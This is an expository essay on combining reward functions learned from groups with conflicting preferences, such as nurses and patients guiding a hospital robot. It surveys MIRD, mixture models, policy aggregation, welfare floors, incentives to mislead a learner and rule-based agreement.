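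The hospital will need somebody to act for patients who can neither steer nor answer. Before relying on relatives or nurses, it can at least test how well they do this by asking them to predict the answers of patients who can respond, then comparing the predictions with what those patients choose.

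## What can be done without assuming one shared reward?

Suppose the hospital has run its tests and found that nurses and patients want different things. It can fit a separate reward function to each group, R_N for the nurses and R_P for the patients, but the ward has only one robot, so the hospital still has to decide what the robot should do when R_N and R_P conflict.

### Staying uncertain between the sources

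Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, start with a conflict within one person. Alice says she wants avocado toast, but she nearly always eats cake. A program that learns from her words becomes confident that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her behaviour becomes confident that she prefers cake, so at least one of them is wrong. Multiplying the two likelihoods doesn't resolve this, because every candidate reward makes one source very improbable, and the resulting posterior may mean little. They prefer that the program fall back to a wider distribution over possible rewards.

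Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), builds this spread one reward function at a time:

1. Draw a random share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of runs. Each run comes from a robot that follows the first reward with probability b, and otherwise from a robot that follows the second.
3. Fit one reward function to the whole set, as if a single demonstrator had made all the runs.
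4. Repeat with a new b.

Step 3 is an ordinary shared-reward fit, but MIRD repeats it with many different mixtures and keeps all the resulting rewards. A robot that follows any of these rewards has average features between those of the two original robots. For example, if the nurses' robot and the patients' robot pass beds at the same average distance, so does every robot that follows one of these rewards. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, each of these robots does at least as well on it as the worse of the two originals.

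The result of simply adding the nurse's and the patient's rewards depends on the scale of each one. For the three original runs, tripling the patient's rewards changed the winner from the medium run to the slow one. MIRD is less sensitive to scale, because tripling a reward doesn't change which run scores highest on it. But if the two simulated robots always choose their best run, every simulated run is fast or slow, and no robot in the spread drives at medium pace, the compromise that both people would probably accept.

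A variant, MIRD-IF (for "independent features"), can find the medium run. It mixes the two rewards one feature at a time. The nurse's weights on speed and quiet are 0.8 and 0.2, and the patient's are 0.2 and 0.8, so MIRD-IF also forms the pairs 0.8 and 0.8, and 0.2 and 0.2. The medium run is best under both new pairs. The number of combinations doubles with each feature the sources disagree on.

| Property | Addition | MIRD | MIRD-IF |
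|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps any single feature of behaviour on which both rewards agree | No | Yes | No |
| Keeps the behaviour if both rewards lead to exactly the same one | Yes | Yes | No |
| Allows for every feature-by-feature mixture of the weights | No | No | Yes |
| Allows for every trade-off between the two rewards' | No | No | Yes |
| Gives both sources' behaviour about the same probability | No | Yes | Yes |

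Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods in a simulated kitchen, where a robot can irreversibly turn flour into dough and dough into cake or toast, or turn flour directly into pasta. The robot penalizes each action for any future reward it would put out of reach, averaged over the robot's spread of rewards. One source gave 3 points for cake, the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. With MIRD the robot made dough, which can become either cake or toast. With MIRD-IF it saved the flour, because its spread included a reward for pasta alone. In another test, one source gave 1 point for toast and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 for cake, so adding the two rewards always ranks toast first. Of seven methods, MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to let toast overwhelm cake in this way, although the robot sometimes did nothing when using them.

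This caution takes a lot of computation, since every reward in the spread requires a separate fit, and the kitchen was tiny. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also assume that one true reward lies behind both sources, so a robot that pauses can ask Alice what she really wants. The ward has no single true reward. A nurse will tell the robot to go fast and a patient will tell it to go slowly, so more questions won't remove the uncertainty. Pausing also favors the patients over the nurses, because a robot that waits at the ward door makes no noise and delivers nothing. Staying uncertain is a sensible way to avoid doing damage in the meantime, but somebody still has to decide what the robot should do.

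### Sorting the data into several rewards

The hospital knows who is a nurse and who is a patient, but the important division may be another, such as between light and heavy sleepers. A mixture model can infer such groups from the data. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to Babes and others, who in 2011 assigned each demonstration to one of K reward functions, with K fixed in advance. Choi and Kim then inferred the number of groups from the data, for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Bighashdel and colleagues do the same for rewards represented by neural networks.

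Their learner takes one demonstration at a time. The prior probability that it belongs to a group is proportional to the number of other demonstrations already in that group, and a constant α takes the place of this number for a new group. The learner multiplies each prior by the probability that a demonstrator with the group's reward would have made this run. Suppose it has put 12 runs in a speed group (w = 0.8) and 7 in a quiet group (w = 0.2), α is 1, and the next run is slow:

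| Group | Prior | Probability of a slow run | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 12/20 | 0.035 | 7% |
| Quiet | 7/20 | 0.705 | 87% |
| New, with no preference yet | 1/20 | 0.333 | 6% |

In one version of the method, the learner then picks a group at random according to these probabilities, adjusts the reward functions to fit, and moves to the next demonstration. It goes through the data many times.

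Sorting the data by group works much better for long demonstrations than for single answers. In the example, nurses (θ = +1) pick the faster option 62% of the time and patients (θ = −1) pick it 38% of the time. Even a learner that knew both rewards could assign a single answer to the right group only 62% of the time. With a run of 50 choices, it would be right about 96% of the time. So a hybrid learner could sort the nurses' runs fairly well, but it would have trouble with patients who each gave one anonymous answer.

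The groups may correspond to different goals of the same individual. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) assigns each step of a demonstration to one of K rewards, using a small neural network that keeps track of what has happened so far. When applied with K = 3 to ten thirsty mice in a dark maze with 127 locations, the method found one reward for seeking water, one for going home and one for exploring. It also predicted the mice's movements better than an earlier method of the same kind. One mouse can have all three goals within an hour. Similarly, a mixture model on the ward might put the same nurses in one group when they are in a hurry and in another when they are on their way back, and the hospital could mistake these for two different groups of staff.

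Even after the learner has found the groups, the hospital still has to combine their rewards wherever one decision by the robot affects more than one group. It can avoid this in some places, for example by letting the robot drive fast in a basement that only staff use, but not outside the patients' rooms. Weighting each group by its size would again count demonstrations instead of people, and each fitted reward has its own scale. A mixture model shows the disagreement that the pooled fit hid, but the hospital still has to settle it.

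### Recording who said what

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* considers how much a learner gains from knowing who gave each answer. It recommends maximising the average reward across types of user. Anonymous answers can't always identify that average, as the example of the nearly silent run showed.

A small amount of information about identity already helps. If answers split evenly between two runs, everybody may be indifferent, or half the ward may feel strongly each way. The anonymous totals are the same. But if the hospital knows which answers came from the same person, it can ask each question twice. Indifferent people will repeat their answer half the time, and people with strong views will nearly always repeat it. From such linked answers a learner can estimate how much the reward difference Δ varies across people, and use it in the approximation

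share choosing the fast run ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) × Var(Δ),

where Δ̄ is the average difference and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic curve. The usual pooled fit keeps only the first term. When Δ̄ is positive, σ″ is negative, so disagreement pulls the share back towards one half and the pooled fit underestimates Δ̄. In a simulation with three types of user, the correction brought the trained system closer to the best one. It is only an approximation, though, and it vanishes near an even split. It therefore wouldn't have rescued the nearly silent run, which won about half its comparisons.

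If one user of every type answers every question, the learner can find the total reward exactly by using only the questions on which everyone agrees. Suppose the fast run is better by 0.5 for the nurse and worse by 1.5 for the patient. Both pick the fast run with probability 0.622 × 0.182 = 0.114, and both pick the slow run with probability 0.378 × 0.818 = 0.309. The ratio of the first probability to the second is e⁻¹, and −1 is the sum of the two differences in reward. In this example, the learner discards the 58% of cases in which the nurse and patient disagree.

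The paper then proves that this waste is unavoidable for a large class of direct alignment methods, which train a system straight from the answers without fitting a reward function first. If there are more than three types of user and their answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, any method in this class that reliably finds the best system must discard every question on which the types disagree. With ten types, each evenly split, only one question in 512 would remain. In a test with three simulated preferences about text length, using only answers that agreed raised a reward model's accuracy from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, the experimenters redrew the three answers to each question until they matched, which a hospital couldn't do with its patients and nurses.

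Designers can fit a separate reward function to each group, average the functions, and train the robot on the average. This uses all the data and requires one extra model per group, which is little extra work for a ward with two groups. But it doesn't give the rewards a common unit, so a practised nurse still appears to care more than a tired patient.

### Voting over everything the robot could do

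*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) needs no common unit of reward. It also starts from a separate reward function for each person, but uses it only to rank the robot's possible policies. There are infinitely many policies, since a robot can drive fast 50% of the time or 50.1%, so a policy can't be ranked by counting the ones a person likes less. The paper measures their volume instead. It represents each policy by how often it leads to each situation and action. Together, the policies fill a solid shape with flat sides, and a policy's rank for a person is the fraction of the shape's volume made up of policies that person likes less.

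For the three-run robot, the shape is a triangle with the fast, medium and slow runs at its corners, and each point in it is a policy. A nurse with rewards 4, 3 and 1 prefers always driving at medium pace to two-thirds of the policies in the triangle, and so does a patient with rewards 1, 3 and 4. For any other policy, at least one of them prefers it to less than two-thirds of the triangle. Tripling the patient's rewards or adding 10 to each doesn't change this result, because the patient still ranks the policies in the same order.

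The max-quantile rule chooses the policy whose lowest rank from any person is as high as possible. Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that every person ranks above at least 1/e (about 37%) of all policies, however many people there are and whatever they want. The policy at the centre of gravity of the shape representing all policies meets this guarantee. They also adapt the Borda rule, approval voting, and a rule under which any 30% of the people can veto 30% of the policies. Some rules are much harder to compute than others. For example, finding the policy that is the favourite of the most people is intractable in general, even approximately.

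In an experiment by Alamdari and colleagues, a program guarded five warehouses but could check only one at a time. Each of five people cared about a different warehouse, and their penalties for an accident were on very different scales. The Gini index of inequality between them (0 means complete equality) was 0.44 when the program maximised the sum of rewards, 0.29 when it helped whoever was worst off, and about 0.02 under both Borda and max-quantile. But each person's result was measured on a scale from their own worst policy to their own best, which leaves out differences in the size of the penalties. If the people with larger penalties really did have more to lose, it was right to favour them, as maximising the sum did.

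Volume also depends on how the engineers describe the robot. Suppose they add a second fast mode that is almost identical to the first. Fast driving now takes up more of the shape, so the medium run beats only 44% of policies for the nurse and 89% for the patient. Max-quantile would then make the robot drive fast some of the time, although nobody's wishes have changed. As with the squeaky copy of the slow run, the rule needs no common unit, but its result depends on which options are listed.

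### Putting a floor under each person's welfare

Wojtowicz and colleagues accept a common unit and make the remaining choices explicit. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of features, and they summarise a finished system by its impact. For each decision the system will face, they subtract one half from the probability that it chooses the first of two options, then multiply the feature differences between the options by the result. The impact is the average of these products over all decisions. To find a person's welfare relative to a system that tosses a coin, they multiply each feature's impact by that person's weight for the feature and add up the results. Welfare depends on a system's internal settings in a complicated way, but it is linear in the impact, so choosing the best system, with or without a required guarantee, becomes a linear optimisation problem, which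 computers solve easily.

Suppose the robot makes one run in the main corridor and one in a side corridor. In the main corridor, a fast run raises the nurse's reward by 2 and lowers the patient's by 1, compared with a slow run. In the side corridor, it raises the nurse's reward by 1 and lowers the patient's by 0.8.

| Rule | Fast in main corridor | Fast in side corridor | Nurse | Patient | Total |
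|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 100% | +1.5 | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| Highest total with the patient at 0 or above | 90% | 0% | +0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Nurse or patient decides, by coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The floor in the second row halves the total. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a system with such floors behaves like one that maximises a weighted sum, with extra weight for anybody who would otherwise fall below their floor. Here the patient counts twice. The hospital can therefore debate how much harm is acceptable, which people understand, rather than what the weights should be.

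Wojtowicz and colleagues computed such systems for real people's choices about who should get a kidney, where a charity should send donated food, whom a self-driving car should spare, and which language-model response is better. In the kidney and food data, people disagreed mostly about how much each feature matters. In the other two data sets, they also disagreed about whether a feature counts for or against an option, as the nurses and patients do about speed. The method requires features that capture what people care about, a good forecast of the decisions the system will face, and somebody to set the floors. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that the pooled fit already distributes harm among people, and that their method only makes that distribution open to challenge.

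### Who gains from misleading the robot

Once people know how the hospital will combine their wishes, they may have a reason to misrepresent them. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that this is nearly unavoidable. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applies his theorem to a robot that learns from several demonstrators, each of whom wants it to serve them. A rule is straightforward if everybody has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do. Suppose the demonstrators may have any preferences about the robot's later behaviour and care about little else. Then a straightforward rule that doesn't involve chance either allows only two outcomes or lets one person decide. Gibbard's 1978 theorem extends this to rules that involve chance. Roughly, a straightforward rule of this kind must be a lottery over rules that each either have only two possible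 outcomes or let one person pick from a menu.

The coin toss in the last row of the table is such a lottery, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call a random dictatorship. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if the lottery picks them, and then they get what they asked for. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single system can imitate the lottery on average, either exactly or as closely as the designer likes. Their assumptions also permit some rules that Gibbard's theorem excludes, such as a separate majority vote for each corridor. These rules give nobody a reason to lie, because rewards add up across decisions and so nobody needs to trade a vote in one corridor for a result in the other. But neither the lottery nor the majority votes depend on how much people care. In the worst case, when a few people strongly want something that most people mildly oppose, a random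 dictatorship can lose almost all the available welfare, though the losses were limited in the four data sets.

Learning from demonstrations is easy to exploit if the learner imitates an average. Suppose the robot matches the average speed of two demonstrators. A nurse who wants a speed of 3, and knows that her colleague has demonstrated 1, can get it by demonstrating 5. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, show that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration even in more complicated tasks. Alamdari and colleagues, by contrast, expect manipulation to be difficult when a program infers rewards from behaviour, because people would have to work out which actions lead to which inferred reward. Few nurses would do the calculation that Fickinger and colleagues describe, which requires knowing what everybody else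 demonstrated, but a nurse can still exaggerate by driving faster than she really wants, without calculating anything.

What may keep the nurse honest is that she has to live with her own run. If she is steering a real delivery, a demonstration at speed 5 may spill her samples. Fickinger and colleagues write a demonstrator's aim as

λ × (reward from her own run) + (expected reward from the robot's later run),

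where λ is the importance of her own run relative to the robot's. Suppose every run's reward is a whole number between 0 and M. A misleading run then costs her at least one point, which counts λ times, and it can gain her at most M from the robot. If λ is greater than M, she should be honest whatever rule the robot uses.

A smaller λ can still reduce the incentive to mislead the robot. Suppose three people vote by demonstrating, with the most common run winning and ties broken at random. The nurse's rewards are 4 for the fast run, 3 for the medium and 1 for the slow, and the other two people have demonstrated the medium and the slow run. If she honestly drives fast, the three-way tie gives her an average reward of 8/3, but if she drives at medium pace, the medium run wins and she gets 3. With λ = 0, she therefore gains a third of a point by misleading the robot. With λ = 1, misleading it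 also loses her a full point on her own run, so she drives fast. Fickinger and colleagues calculated that a person has a reason to mislead in this vote under a third of all possible sets of rewards when λ = 0, and under a ninth when λ = 1.

λ, the weight on the demonstrator's own rewards, would probably not be large on a hospital ward. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues note that this weight rises with the number of demonstrations she gives and falls with how often the robot acts afterwards. λ is very small for a nurse who steers the robot for one morning and then shares a corridor with it for five years, and close to zero if the hospital collects its demonstrations with an empty trolley in a training room. In one simulated grid, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when λ was above about 100.

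Exaggerating in a preference answer has, almost by definition, no consequences for the person answering. A patient can pick the slow recording every time, even if he finds the fast one perfectly acceptable, and lose nothing. As the earlier calculation showed, if enough patients do this, the merged reward can switch from favoring speed to favoring quiet. So when nurses teach the robot during real deliveries and patients only click on recordings, patients can exaggerate with less consequence to themselves than nurses can, and a learner that takes both at face value will give patients more influence than their wishes justify. The hospital could reduce this advantage by acting on some of the answers, for example by sending the robot past the patient's door that night at the pace he picked.

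Even an honest demonstration reveals only a person's favourite option. Fickinger and colleagues propose fixing this by having the robot carry out each choice only the first time a person makes it. To keep earning reward, people then have to choose their second favourite, then their third, and so reveal their whole ranking.

### Agreeing on rules instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that combining preferences is the right aim. They argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. A ward might agree that the robot drives no faster than walking pace past occupied rooms at night, unless it is carrying an urgent blood sample. Nurses and patients can both accept this rule without agreeing on how many minutes of delay are worth an hour of sleep. Preference answers would still be useful evidence about which rules would work, but no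 sum of them would determine the rule.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a language model that could write copyrighted stories. Most users might say they would enjoy this, and a method that adds up their answers would allow it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might instead have a veto, either because respect for them requires it or because everyone would accept such a policy after thinking it through. They also argue that a company has little incentive to build a system that serves all of humanity impartially, but that companies and users with different interests can still gain from a common set of limits. They add that learning to follow a few rules takes much less information than learning everybody's preferences.

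People may not agree on which rules a system should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers could use rules people would hypothetically accept, and that each party can run its own system where it hardly affects others. They concede that disagreement is more dangerous when one party's system harms another, but expect people to agree at least on minimum safety standards. They add that any method of combining preferences also requires agreement on whose preferences count and by how much, and that agreeing on rules should be easier.

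That last reply is persuasive for the ward, where a speed limit at night is much easier to discuss than a value of θ. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is weaker, because the hospital can't predict what the patients would accept without knowing what they want and how strongly, which brings back most of the earlier problems. Real negotiations have a different weakness, because the result depends on who can hold out. Nurses have a union and will still be there next year, while a patient who needs medicine tonight can't wait for a better deal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise this and ask for agreements that start from a fair position, or that nobody could reasonably reject, but they leave open which of these standards is right.

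The robot will still need a reward function for whatever the rules permit. A night-time speed limit, for example, doesn't determine how it should take a corner or how fast it should go at noon. If the rules cover the worst conflicts, less depends on how the hospital combines the remaining preferences. Patients who arrive next month won't have agreed to the rules, so the ward would need to reopen them from time to time.
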